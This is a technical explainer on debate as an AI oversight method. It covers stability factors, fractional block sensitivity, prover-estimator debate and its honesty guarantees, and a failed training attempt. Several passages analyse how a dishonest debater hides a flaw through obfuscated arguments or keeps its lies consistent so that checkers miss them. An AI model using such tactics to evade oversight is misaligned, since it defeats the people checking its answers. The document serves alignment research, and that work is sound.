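Irving also proved the noisy theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not yet memory use.

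The Lean version also uses a slightly weaker condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. In the paper, the same K must hold for every input, so if a majority-vote procedure has a 50–49 split on one question, its K must be at least 50 for every question. The Lean version fixes the input and varies only the oracle, so a debate about a question with a 66–33 split can use the smaller K for that question.

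### Answers that only the debaters know

Irving expected later work to add further oracles for machine heuristics that people lack, and the follow-up post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* does this. A model may have learned from an enormous amount of data to answer a question quickly, while a version of its reasoning that people could check might have to go through much of that data. According to the post, such a version probably exists and is at most polynomially longer. But if the model takes t steps and the checkable version takes t^100, the transcript would be too long to write.

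The extended model therefore has a debater oracle D alongside the human oracle H. Either may return 0, 1 or "I don't know". D gives the same answer as H wherever H has one, and also answers some questions that H can't. Each answer from D can be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge. Suppose a computation has 1,000 steps, each an answer from D, and each answer expands into 1,000 human-checkable steps. A full transcript would have a million steps. With recursion, Alice writes the 1,000 top-level steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one, for a total of 2,000. With k levels of t steps each, recursion reduces the transcript from t^k steps to about kt.

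Recursion makes obfuscation possible again, because Alice can write 0 or 1 where D would return "I don't know". If one of those answers is wrong, Bob may have to expand all 1,000 to find it, which brings the total back to a million steps. Obfuscation was impossible in the original protocol because both debaters could work out the correct entry for every step.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. For RSA-2048, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate which interval contains a factor of the product. If the copy can't answer correctly, Bob may continue the debate on his own question, whose answer he knows. If it can, he must dispute one of Alice's original steps.

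For this to work, Bob must be able to construct a question together with its answer, and Alice must be unable to tell the question from a real one. This isn't always possible. In a puzzle like those in Bitcoin mining, the task is to find a string that makes a scrambling function return a fixed value, so Bob can't construct a solved example without solving the puzzle himself. If the required value can vary, he can pick a string, compute its value and ask Alice to find a string that produces it.

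A reader raised the more basic objection that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that Bob would then need to show that his question was about as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to express this kind of similarity in a useful form.

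## What it means for a computation to be stable

The Lipschitz constant K limits the effect of small errors on a whole computation. Recursive protocols need such a limit for each split, because the debaters build the tree as they argue. The limit must also cover errors that occur together. In doubly-efficient debate, each human answer comes from a fresh random draw, so one unlucky answer does not make another more likely. But mistakes about an argument's subclaims often have a common cause. For example, 40 of the 99 papers on a modelling assumption might rely on the same faulty dataset.

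### How much an error can grow in one split

Stability limits how likely an aggregator is to give a wrong answer when some of the answers it receives may be wrong. If the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim is wrong with probability at most rho times ε. For example, suppose people misjudge each of the 99 papers with probability at most 1%. The majority vote is then wrong at most 4% of the time if rho is 4, but may be wrong up to half the time if rho is 50.

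The current definition comes from the July 2026 revision of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate. Write M for the aggregator, z* for the list of correct answers, and z for the list that M actually receives, which is random. A split is stable with factor rho if the following holds for every random list z:

if P[z_i ≠ z*_i] ≤ ε for each subclaim i, then P[M(z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ rho · ε

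The condition on the subclaims applies to each one separately and doesn't restrict how their errors are related. The bound on M therefore has to hold even if an opponent arranges the errors to do as much damage as possible.

This table shows how much the arrangement matters in a majority vote on three true subclaims. In every row, each subclaim gets the wrong answer 10% of the time.

| Arrangement of the errors | Probability that the majority is wrong |
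|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 2.8% |
| All three wrong together | 10% |
| Exactly two wrong at a time | 15% |

In the last row, the two subclaims in each of the three possible pairs are wrong together 5% of the time. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so it is wrong 10% of the time, and the three subclaims have 0.3 errors on average. A wrong verdict needs at least two errors, so no arrangement of the errors can make the verdict wrong more than 15% of the time. The last row reaches that limit, so rho is 1.5 for this split.

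### The 2025 definition and the error in the main theorem

The first version of the paper, from 2025, used a different definition. The aggregator received its answers one at a time, and the probability of each answer could depend on the answers before it. Write z_<i for the answers that come before subclaim i, p_i(z_<i) for the true probability that the next answer is 1, and q_i(z_<i) for a mistaken estimate of it. The definition considered all estimates with

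|p_i(z_<i) − q_i(z_<i)| < ε for every subclaim i and every sequence of earlier answers

and required that replacing the true probabilities with these estimates change the probability of M returning 1 by less than rho · ε. It also required rho to be below 1, so a claim had to be more reliable than its least reliable subclaim. Brown-Cohen and Irving explained this with an example in which Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability and should then believe the main claim with, say, 95%. The error falls from 10% to 5%, which corresponds to a rho of 1/2, the value in the main theorem.

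Such a reduction is possible only if the errors are close to independent. In the majority vote on three subclaims, the 2025 definition allowed the second answer at most a 10% chance of error, even when the first was wrong. Of the three arrangements in the table, only the independent one meets that condition, and it gives a rho of 0.28. The reduction is much larger with more subclaims. If 99 subclaims are all true and each has a 1% chance of error regardless of the earlier answers, the majority is wrong less than once in 10^71 votes.

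The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* points out that several pieces of evidence may depend on the same assumption or upstream source. When that assumption or source is wrong, all of them are wrong together. If this happens 1% of the time, each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time, just as it would be if the errors were independent, so spot checks on single pieces can't reveal that the errors are correlated. But the majority vote is also wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces of evidence there are.

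The main theorem of the 2025 paper contained an error for a related reason. In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the earlier answers. The protocol draws a single sequence of answers from these probabilities, and Alice looks for mistakes along that sequence. The proof that an honest Alice can win applied the stability condition whenever Bob's probabilities were nearly right along the sequence drawn, but the condition required them to be nearly right along every sequence.

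Suppose that all 99 subclaims are true, and Bob gives the first a 1% chance of being false. He then says that the rest are certainly true if the first is drawn as true, and certainly false if it is drawn as false. In 99 draws out of 100, Alice sees only one error, of 1%. Yet Bob's probabilities make the majority vote wrong 1% of the time, which is twice what a rho of 1/2 would allow.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it. The corrected definition limits only how often each subclaim is wrong overall, so it covers shared blind spots and strategies like Bob's.

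It also means that rho can't be below 1 unless the aggregator returns the same answer whatever the subclaims are. Take any set of subclaims that would flip the aggregator's answer if they were all wrong. Suppose they are all wrong together with probability ε and all right otherwise. No subclaim is wrong more often than ε, and the claim is wrong with probability ε, so rho is at least 1. In the worst case, then, the most a good split can do is avoid increasing the error.

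The correction partly answers an objection Barnes raised in 2025. She pointed out that requiring a claim's error to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The corrected definition gives such arguments a rho, but it is large, so a protocol that depends on a small rho still gains nothing from them.

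### Fractional block sensitivity

Finding rho directly would mean searching every possible arrangement of errors. Theorists can instead use an existing measure from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm must read to compute a result. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan with introducing the measure. Li and colleagues base their debate protocol on the measure's equivalence to stability.

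A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them flip together, change the aggregator's answer. In the majority vote on three true subclaims, the sensitive blocks are the three pairs and the full set of three. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely:

- Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0.
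- For each subclaim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1.
- Make the total weight of all the blocks as large as possible.

With three true subclaims, the best solution gives each pair a weight of 1/2. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so the weights on those pairs add up to its limit of 1, and the total weight over all three pairs is 1.5.

This is the same as the worst arrangement of errors. Multiply each weight by ε and treat the result as the probability that the subclaims in that block, and no others, are wrong. The limit on each subclaim then becomes the condition that it is wrong with probability at most ε. The total becomes the probability that the claim is wrong. Conversely, any arrangement of errors that meets the condition gives a valid set of weights when its probabilities are divided by ε. The largest possible probability of a wrong claim is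 therefore ε times the fractional block sensitivity, which makes that number equal to rho. (If ε is larger than 1/rho, the product is more than 1 and the bound has no force.)

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

- Give each subclaim i a weight t_i of at least 0.
- In every sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims must add up to at least 1.
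- Make the total weight of all the subclaims as small as possible.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing and hitting. The original program packs as much weight as possible into the blocks without overloading any subclaim. The dual puts as little weight as possible on the subclaims while still hitting every block.

Any valid set of dual weights gives an upper limit on rho. Whenever the claim is wrong, the wrong subclaims form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. No subclaim is wrong more often than ε, so the combined weight of the wrong subclaims is on average at most ε times the total weight of all subclaims. The claim therefore can't be wrong more often than that. By linear programming duality, the two programs have the same optimal value, so the lowest upper limit is rho itself. With three true subclaims,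 weights of 1/2 each are enough, and the total is again 1.5.

A checker can also use the dual weights to choose which subclaim to check. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with three subclaims, all of which she says are true. At least two of them must be false, so a checker who picks one at random finds a false one with probability at least 2/3, or 1/1.5. In general, a checker who picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its dual weight finds a false one with probability at least 1/rho. Bob chooses this way in FBS debate, the protocol of Li and colleagues.

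Fractional weights are essential here. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) notes that restricting the block weights to whole numbers gives an older measure, block sensitivity, which is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. For three true subclaims, block sensitivity is 1 because any two pairs share a subclaim, so it would miss the arrangement that makes the majority wrong 15% of the time.

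Kulkarni and Tal place fractional block sensitivity between block sensitivity and certificate complexity, which is the smallest number of answers that settles the outcome. For three true subclaims, the three measures are 1, 1.5 and 2. They also note that, up to a constant factor, the fractional measure equals the number of answers a randomised checker has to read. The checker must always accept a correct list of answers and reject a list at least half the time if the real answers would give the opposite outcome.

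Making certain that a claim is true can take much more checking than having a good chance of catching an error if it is false. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the modelling assumption. A reader who wants to be certain that a majority support it has to confirm 50 of them. But if the majority is against the assumption, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrongly labelled, and checking three of the 66 at random exposes an error about 60% of the time.

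### What rho is for common aggregators

The table gives the value of rho for several aggregators, assuming in each case that the answers described are the correct ones.

| Aggregator and answers | What must flip to change the outcome | rho |
|---|---|---|
| AND of q subclaims, all true | any one | q |
| AND, with at least one false | every false one | 1 |
| OR, with at least one true | every true one | 1 |
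| OR of q subclaims, all false | any one | q |
| XOR of q subclaims | any one | q |
| Majority of 3, all true | 2 of the 3 | 1.5 |
| Majority of 3, two true | 1 of the 2 | 2 |
| Majority of 99, all true | 50 of the 99 | 1.98 |
| Majority of 99, 66 true | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99, 50 true | 1 of the 50 | 50 |

If all q subclaims of an AND are true, each one alone is a sensitive block. Each block can have a weight of 1 without any subclaim's total weight exceeding 1, so rho is q. An opponent can achieve this, as in an obfuscated argument, by making exactly one subclaim wrong at a time, each with probability ε.

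A false AND becomes true only if all its false subclaims become true. There is only one sensitive block, so rho is 1 however many subclaims there are. The same applies to a true OR, which becomes false only if all its true subclaims become false.

Suppose that in a majority vote the number of true subclaims is a, and k of them have to flip to change the outcome. A dual weight of 1/k on each true subclaim hits every sensitive block, and the weights total a/k. An opponent who picks k of the true subclaims at random and makes them all wrong reaches the same value, so rho is a/k. With 66 of 99 true, this is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give the value as 4 because they assume a large number of subclaims. A vote that is two thirds true then changes only if a sixth of all the answers flip, and 2/3 divided by 1/6 is 4.

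Rho rises quickly as the majority narrows. For a large vote in which a share s of the answers are true, rho is s/(s − 1/2). At 90% true it is 2.25, at 60% it is 6, and at 55% it is 11. For the 66–33 vote, rho is higher than K, which was about 2.8, because rho allows for errors that occur together.

Rho depends on the answers as well as the aggregator, so the two sides of a question may need very different arguments. For example, a single bad paper would refute the claim that none of the 99 papers has a serious error, so rho is 99 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false.

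A small rho doesn't mean that the debaters can find the correct answers. In the debate about RSA-2048, Alice claimed that each of ten intervals contained no factor. Nine of those claims are true and one is false, so the AND of the correct answers is false and rho is 1. Yet neither debater knows which interval contains the factor. At the answers Alice gave, with all ten claims true, rho is 10. The value of rho therefore depends on whether a protocol measures it at the correct answers, as the definition above does, or at the answers a debater asserts.

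When some subclaims matter more than others, the dual weights are unequal. Suppose a claim holds if a theorem is correct and at least two of three studies are sound, and that all four subclaims are true. An error in the theorem alone would refute the claim, so the theorem needs a weight of 1. It would take errors in two studies to refute the claim, so each study needs a weight of only 1/2. The total is 2.5, and a checker should pick the theorem 40% of the time and each study 20% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate* corresponds to giving every answer the same weight. In this example, equal weights would have to be 1 each, for a total of 4.

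### How rho compounds over the levels of a tree

Suppose every split in a decomposition tree has a factor of at most rho and each leaf is wrong with probability at most ε. Then each claim one level above the leaves is wrong with probability at most rho · ε, each claim on the next level with probability at most rho² · ε, and the claim at the top of a tree of depth d with probability at most rho^d · ε. We can repeat this step at every level because the definition doesn't restrict how errors are related, so the errors from one level meet the condition for the next even if they are strongly correlated.

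The bound can't be improved in general. Li and colleagues prove that if every split has a factor of at least rho and every leaf is a different question, the factor for the whole tree is at least rho^d. The result fails without the second condition. For example, if all q leaves of an AND are the same question, the tree depends on only one answer, and its factor is 1.

A tree has q^d leaves, so the advantage of a stable tree depends on how far rho is below q, and it grows with every level. The table compares trees of width 3 and depth 10, each with 3^10 = 59,049 leaves.

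| Aggregator at every split | rho | rho^10 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, all subclaims true | 1.5 | about 58 |
| Majority, two of three subclaims in agreement | 2 | 1,024 |
| AND, all subclaims true | 3 | 59,049 |

To overturn the majority at the top, an opponent has to falsify two of its three subclaims, then two of the three below each of those, and so on down to the leaves. After ten levels, this takes 2^10 = 1,024 false leaves out of 59,049, or about one in 58. In the AND tree, a single false leaf is enough to overturn the result.

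An opponent who chooses the pairs at random makes the top claim wrong every time, even though each leaf is wrong only about 1.7% of the time. To keep the probability of a wrong top claim below 10%, every leaf must be wrong less than about 0.17% of the time. The 1.7% error rate is a problem only because the errors can be correlated. If they were independent, repeated voting would remove almost all of them within a few levels.

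In the running example, which has 970,299 leaves, rho^d is about 59 if two thirds of the answers agree at every split and 125,000 if every vote is 50 to 49.

Rearranging an AND doesn't reduce rho^d. Its rho always equals its width, so rho^d equals the number of leaves whether the argument is one list of a million steps or twenty levels of pairs. For the majority tree with all subclaims true, rho^d grows roughly as the number of leaves to the power 0.37. This is much slower growth, but a big enough tree can still take too much computation to check.

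A few fragile steps are tolerable. If one of the ten levels in the majority tree is an AND of three true subclaims, the factor for that level rises from 1.5 to 3, and the factor for the whole tree doubles from about 58 to about 115. If all ten levels are ANDs, the factor for the whole tree rises about a thousandfold.

Barnes made a similar point in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She argued that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about which debater is dishonest. The quantity rho^d combines stability and compactness. It is 64 for a tree with a rho of 4 and a depth of 3, and about 58 for a tree with a rho of 1.5 and a depth of 10. The steps of a short argument can therefore be less stable than those of a long one.

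## Prover-estimator debate: the rules, and why an honest prover needs stability

Bob can't name the false subclaim in an obfuscated argument, so prover-estimator debate only requires him, as the estimator, to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, and in which direction. If neither debater can locate the flaw in her argument, she can't do this.

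Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing a large code change. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading the code, but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. Alice must then supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob has doubts about each one. This is harder for an honest Alice because a dishonest Bob can express a small doubt about everything. Whether small doubts are enough to defeat a true claim depends on rho, the factor by which errors in the subclaims can grow in the claim they support.

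### The rules

In the July 2026 revision, all parties fix the aggregator, the depth d and a value of rho in advance. Every payoff depends on the reward ratio r = 1/rho. The rounds are numbered from d down to 0.

1. Alice answers the question with a 1 (yes) or a 0 (no).
2. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is 1.
3. The protocol draws a 1 or a 0 with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns an initial reward of r^(d+1).
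4. Each round k starts with a bet by Alice on Bob's probability for the current claim. She bets +1 if she thinks it is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right.
5. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
6. Bob gives a joint distribution over the answers to the subclaims, which means a probability for every possible list of q answers.
7. The protocol draws one list from this distribution and applies the aggregator to it. If the result is M and Bob's earlier probability for the claim was p, Alice earns r^k × (her bet) × (M − p).
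8. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it is the total probability of all the lists in which it is true.
9. Steps 4 to 8 repeat until round 0, when the current claim is a leaf. Alice bets once more, a person answers the question at the leaf with H (1 or 0), and Alice earns (her bet) × (H − p).

Whatever Alice earns, Bob loses.

Step 7 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose Bob gave a claim 80%, and Alice bet that this was too high. He then gives a joint distribution with a 50% chance that most of the subclaims are true. M is 0.5 on average, so M − p averages −0.3, and with her bet of −1 Alice gains 0.3 × r^k. If she had bet that Bob was too low, she would have lost the same amount. No human takes part in this step, because it only compares Bob's new probabilities with his old one.

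Bob has to give a joint distribution because the relationship between the errors also affects how often the aggregator returns 1. A joint distribution over three subclaims has eight entries, but one over 99 subclaims has about 6 × 10^29, so the theory treats the width as a small constant. For a language model playing Bob, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest estimating probabilities from several sampled answers, or from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word.

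In round 0, each leaf concerns a small part of an underlying proof that nobody has written out in full. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate writes that part, and the human judges it. Like cross-examination, this safeguard prevents Alice from adapting the proof to the path the debate took.

### Why the stakes grow

The amount at stake grows by a factor of rho each round. The table shows the stakes for a tree of depth 3 with rho set to 4, about the value for a 66–33 majority in the running example.

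| Stage | What Bob's probability is compared with | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Alice's answer | 1/256 |
| Round 3 | His own joint distribution for the first split | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | His own joint distribution for the second split | 1/16 |
| Round 1 | His own joint distribution for the third split | 1/4 |
| Round 0 | The human answer | 1 |

Suppose instead that every stake is 1, and that Alice defends a true claim with ten levels of three-way majority votes in which every subclaim is true. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0, which deprives her of the whole initial reward. If he spreads this error over random pairs of subclaims at every level, his probabilities stay consistent, and his probability for the leaf is off by only 1.7%. When the human answers, Bob loses 0.017, much less than the 1 he saved by lying about the original claim.

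Growing stakes remove this profit. If Bob's probability for a claim is off by e in round k, he loses r^k × e if he stops lying there and tells the truth about the subclaims. He can postpone the loss by spreading the error over the subclaims, but in a stable split the largest subclaim error must still be at least e/rho. Since the next stake is rho times higher, postponing the loss can't make it smaller.

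### What an honest prover earns

The completeness theorem covers questions for which a correct "yes" and a correct "no" both have a proof that is quick to check with the help of the human-judgement oracle. It has two conditions:

- The decomposition is A-provable: a single strategy available to Alice correctly answers the main question, every subclaim and every part of the underlying proof. The "A" stands for the set of strategies available to her, such as all models of a given architecture and size.
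- Every split that Alice might make in the debate is stable with factor rho.

Suppose each condition holds for all but a share γ of the questions. Then, on a share of at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, an honest Alice earns at least 1/rho^(d+1) on average over the protocol's random draws, however much computing power Bob has.

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving explained why stability alone is not enough. Algebraic techniques can recast a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence, which would make it stable. But this doesn't help Alice if she can't answer the new subclaims.

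The proof gives Alice a simple strategy. She bets +1 on every true claim and −1 on every false one, and always picks the subclaim for which Bob's probability is furthest from the truth. Let e_k be the error in Bob's probability for the claim under debate in round k, so that e_d is his error on the original question and e_0 is his error at the leaf. On average, Alice earns the following:

- **Opening:** r^(d+1) × (1 − e_d), because the draw matches her correct answer with probability 1 − e_d.
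- **Round k, for k from d down to 1:** r^k × (e_k − w), where w is the probability that a list drawn from Bob's distribution makes the aggregator return the wrong answer. Alice picks the subclaim with the largest error, so no subclaim is wrong with probability above e_(k−1), and stability limits w to rho × e_(k−1). As r × rho = 1, she earns at least r^k × e_k − r^(k−1) × e_(k−1).
- **Round 0:** e_0, because the human gives the correct answer and the stake is 1.

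The amount subtracted in each round is the same as the amount added in the next, so all the errors cancel except e_d. The total is at least

r^(d+1) × (1 − e_d) + r^d × e_d = r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) × e_d

The first term on the right is the promised 1/rho^(d+1). The second can't be negative, because r is at most 1. Bob does best by setting e_d to 0, which means telling the truth about the original question. (The sum printed in the paper has the wrong sign and index for the last round. The printed rules also omit the initial reward from the total payoff, although the proofs count it.)

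### An expensive lie and a cheap one

Two small debates show how stability helps Alice. Each has a single split, and r is 2/3, the right setting for a rho of 1.5. Alice honestly defends a true claim, and all her subclaims are true. If Bob were honest too, she would earn (2/3)^2, or 4/9. Instead, he gives the claim a probability of 0 and then looks for the smallest errors consistent with that.

| | Majority of three | AND of ten |
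|---|---|---|
| True rho | 1.5 | 10 |
| Initial reward | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's joint distribution | Two of the three are false, each pair equally likely | One of the ten is false, each equally likely |
| Alice's reward in round 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's probability for each subclaim | 1/3 | 9/10 |
| Alice's reward in round 0 | 2/3 | 1/10 |
| Alice's total | 2/3 | 1/10 |
| Her total if Bob is honest | 4/9 | 4/9 |

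To lie about the majority vote, Bob has to give true subclaims a probability of only 1/3, so the human answer exposes a large error and his loss rises from 4/9 to 2/3. In the AND, he needs only a slight doubt about each subclaim. Alice knows that the claim is true and that each 90% should be 100%, but she can gain only the 10% difference on one subclaim, so the lie cuts Bob's loss from 4/9 to 1/10. With three levels of ten-way ANDs, the lie would leave her with 1/1,000 instead of about 1/5.

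Bob can do even more damage if Alice always bets as she does in the proof. He first gives the true claim a probability of 1, so she collects the initial reward of 4/9 and bets that he is too low. He then switches to the same doubtful distribution over the ten subclaims. The AND comes out false, so she loses 2/3 and recovers only 1/10 at the leaf. She ends up with about −0.12, even though she is honest and her argument is correct. She could avoid this particular loss by betting 0 when she knows that Bob's probability is right. In the majority vote, the same switch gains Bob nothing, because he loses in round 0 what he wins in round 1.

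The protocol can't forbid Bob's probabilities in the AND debate, because an honest estimator should give the same ones when Alice is lying. If she falsely claimed that none of ten intervals contained a factor of RSA-2048, and Bob didn't know which one did, he should give her main claim a probability of 0 and the claim about each interval a probability of 90%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when the decomposition is unstable, so it rejects both. But an honest Alice needs to find only one stable decomposition, and training gives her a reason to prefer it to the unstable ones.

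Setting rho to 10 would restore the guarantee for the AND. Alice would receive 1/100 if Bob told the truth and 1/10 if he lied, so Bob would no longer gain by lying. But the guaranteed reward falls quickly with depth. With three levels it would be 1/10,000, although the tree has only 1,000 leaves.

The most obvious way to decompose a question has the same weakness. Every question the theorem covers has a proof that is quick to check, so Alice can always split the record of that check into two halves and claim both are correct. This claim is an AND, so rho^d is as large as the number of steps. For a check of about a million steps, she earns about one two-millionth of a point. To earn more, she has to find a decomposition whose rho is well below its width.

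### Honest answers at equilibrium

The completeness theorem guarantees an honest Alice a small reward, but training will make her honest only if lying earns her less. By the soundness theorem, Bob can limit her average payoff to roughly 1/rho^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Together, the two theorems determine what happens when both debaters play well.

They do so in a Stackelberg equilibrium, which applies to games where one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, responds to it. Alice leads because her honest strategy works against every Bob. Bob follows because the proof builds his strategy by playing Alice against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed first. In an α-approximate equilibrium, Bob's payoff is within α of the best he could get against Alice's strategy, and Alice's is within α of the best she could get, given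 how Bob would respond to each of her strategies.

The equilibrium theorem requires the following:

- The decomposition is A-provable for all but a share ε/rho^(d+1) of the questions, and stable for all but the same share.
- α is less than ε/rho^(d+1).
- Bob has enough computing power to keep the error term in the soundness theorem down to ε/rho^(d+1).

In every such equilibrium, Alice then answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

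The proof compares Alice's payoff with what she could get by being honest, measuring both in units of 1/rho^(d+1). Suppose she answers a share γ of the questions wrongly. Bob can limit her payoff to 1 − γ + ε, but his actual response may be slightly worse than the best one, so she may get up to another ε. An honest strategy would get her at least 1 − 2ε, where the 2ε allows for questions on which one of the first two conditions fails. Her equilibrium payoff can fall short of this by less than ε, so it is more than 1 − 3ε. It is also at most 1 − γ + 2ε, so γ is less than 5ε.

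These conditions are stricter than they look. With an ε of 1%, the theorem guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct. But in the example with a rho of 4 and a depth of 3, the decomposition has to be stable for all but one question in 25,600, and A-provable for all but the same fraction, because an honest Alice earns only 1/256 of a point on an ordinary question but may lose about one point on an exceptional one. Even then, the guarantee applies to the average over questions, not to any particular one.

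Developers could also use the soundness bound to check whether training has worked. If Bob is close to his best response, Alice's average payoff can't be close to 1/rho^(d+1) unless nearly all her answers are correct. For example, if her payoff is 95% of that amount, and Bob's shortfall and the soundness error are each 1% of it, she must be right on at least 93% of the questions. A much lower payoff would mean that she was answering wrongly or had failed to find stable arguments that she could defend. A high payoff doesn't show that her answers are correct if Bob is poorly trained.

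### How many debates training needs

Training depends on the difference between what honesty and dishonesty earn. The recursive protocol also rewards honesty on average, but if Bob can only guess, the difference may be as small as 1/q^d. In prover-estimator debate, the difference is on the order of 1/rho^d, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal appears after about rho^d debates. For a rho of 4 and a depth of 3, that is 64 debates, compared with 970,299 for random search in a tree of width 99. (The comparison ignores the cost of Bob's joint distribution, which would be prohibitive at that width.)

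This estimate may be too low when the payoffs are noisy. If Bob is unsure about the leaves and gives them 50%, each human answer moves half a point from one debater to the other, but training has to detect a difference of only 1/256 of a point. Averaging out the noise would take tens of thousands of debates, because the number required grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the difference.

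The choice of rho is therefore a compromise. A higher value lets Alice use more fragile arguments, so Bob can defeat fewer true claims with small doubts, but it also lowers her reward for honesty and raises the number of debates needed for training.

### From an equilibrium to a trained model

Because Alice leads, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be harder to reach in training than one in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

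The equilibrium theorem also leaves open whether training would find the winning strategies. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory mostly analyses the game for a judge whose behaviour the debaters already know. In their model, the debaters have to learn how the judge decides by seeing one verdict at a time. The paper gives an example in which opposed debaters may answer half of all questions wrongly however long they continue, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. These debates end in a plain win or loss, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem about prover-estimator payoffs, but it shows that a game can reward the right answers without opposed players learning to give them.

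The first attempt to train language models on the whole protocol failed at this stage. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used reading-comprehension questions and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth. In the main run, which used the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60% and Alice's strategy barely changed.

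Guan and Hou attribute the result to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way such models learn, but they don't think it refutes the protocol. The experiment also fell well short of the theorem's conditions. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, so she had no stable decomposition to defend. Bob learned to match the verdicts of a larger language model that stood in for the human judge, rather than to minimise Alice's payoff.

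## Soundness: how the estimator answers an argument whose flaw he cannot find

To win her bets, Alice has to predict the direction of Bob's errors. Bob can therefore answer an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, as long as she can't tell his probabilities from the truth.

### One hidden flaw

Consider again the false claim that none of ten intervals contains a factor of RSA-2048, and suppose that neither debater knows anything about where the factor is. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%, because exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and each is equally likely to be false. For brevity, assume that a single human answer settles each interval.

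Alice gets no initial reward, because the draw never matches her answer. She can't catch Bob in an inconsistency either, because every list of answers his distribution can produce contains one false subclaim, so the AND always returns 0, as he predicted. Her remaining option is to bet on the human answer. If she picks an interval and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. The opposite bet also averages zero.

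Adding more levels doesn't help Alice. If she splits an interval into ten, Bob divides his 10% doubt among the parts, giving each a 1% chance of containing the factor. After six levels, he gives a leaf a one-in-a-million chance of containing it. Under the recursive protocol, a lying Alice won all but one in a million of these debates. Here she bets correctly just as often, but she gains only a millionth of a point from each correct bet and loses almost a whole point when she is wrong.

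Bob's probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If he gave each of the ten subclaims an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were true, and Alice could profit by betting that his 0 for the main claim was too low. Barnes and Christiano had found this problem in debates between people. An honest debater may know that A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false, and can't express that by giving each a 50% chance. They solved this by making each answer conditional on the earlier ones.

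### What it means to be indistinguishable from the truth

An even split fails if Alice knows something about where the flaw is. For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use outcome indistinguishability, a concept from the theory of prediction. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to explain what a probability can mean for an event that happens only once, such as a patient surviving for five years after a cancer diagnosis. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A forecast of 50% is then wrong for every patient, yet no feasible analysis of the outcomes can refute it.

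In a debate, the forecasts are Bob's probabilities and the outcomes are the correct answers to the subclaims. Write x for everything on the table in a given round: the question, the current claim, its subclaims and Bob's earlier probability. Let g(x) be the correct list of answers to the subclaims and h(x) Bob's joint distribution over such lists. A test f takes x, a list of answers and Bob's distribution, and returns a score between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if every test f in a given family satisfies

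|E[f(x, g(x), h(x))] − E[f(x, z, h(x))]| < δ

where z is a list drawn from h(x), and E is the average over these draws and over the debates that come up.

Alice's payoff in a round is a test of this kind. Anyone can compute it from x, the list of answers and Bob's distribution, by calling Alice a few times to see which subclaim she would pick and how she would bet. If Bob passes all such tests, her average payoff is almost the same whether the answers come from his distribution or are the true ones.

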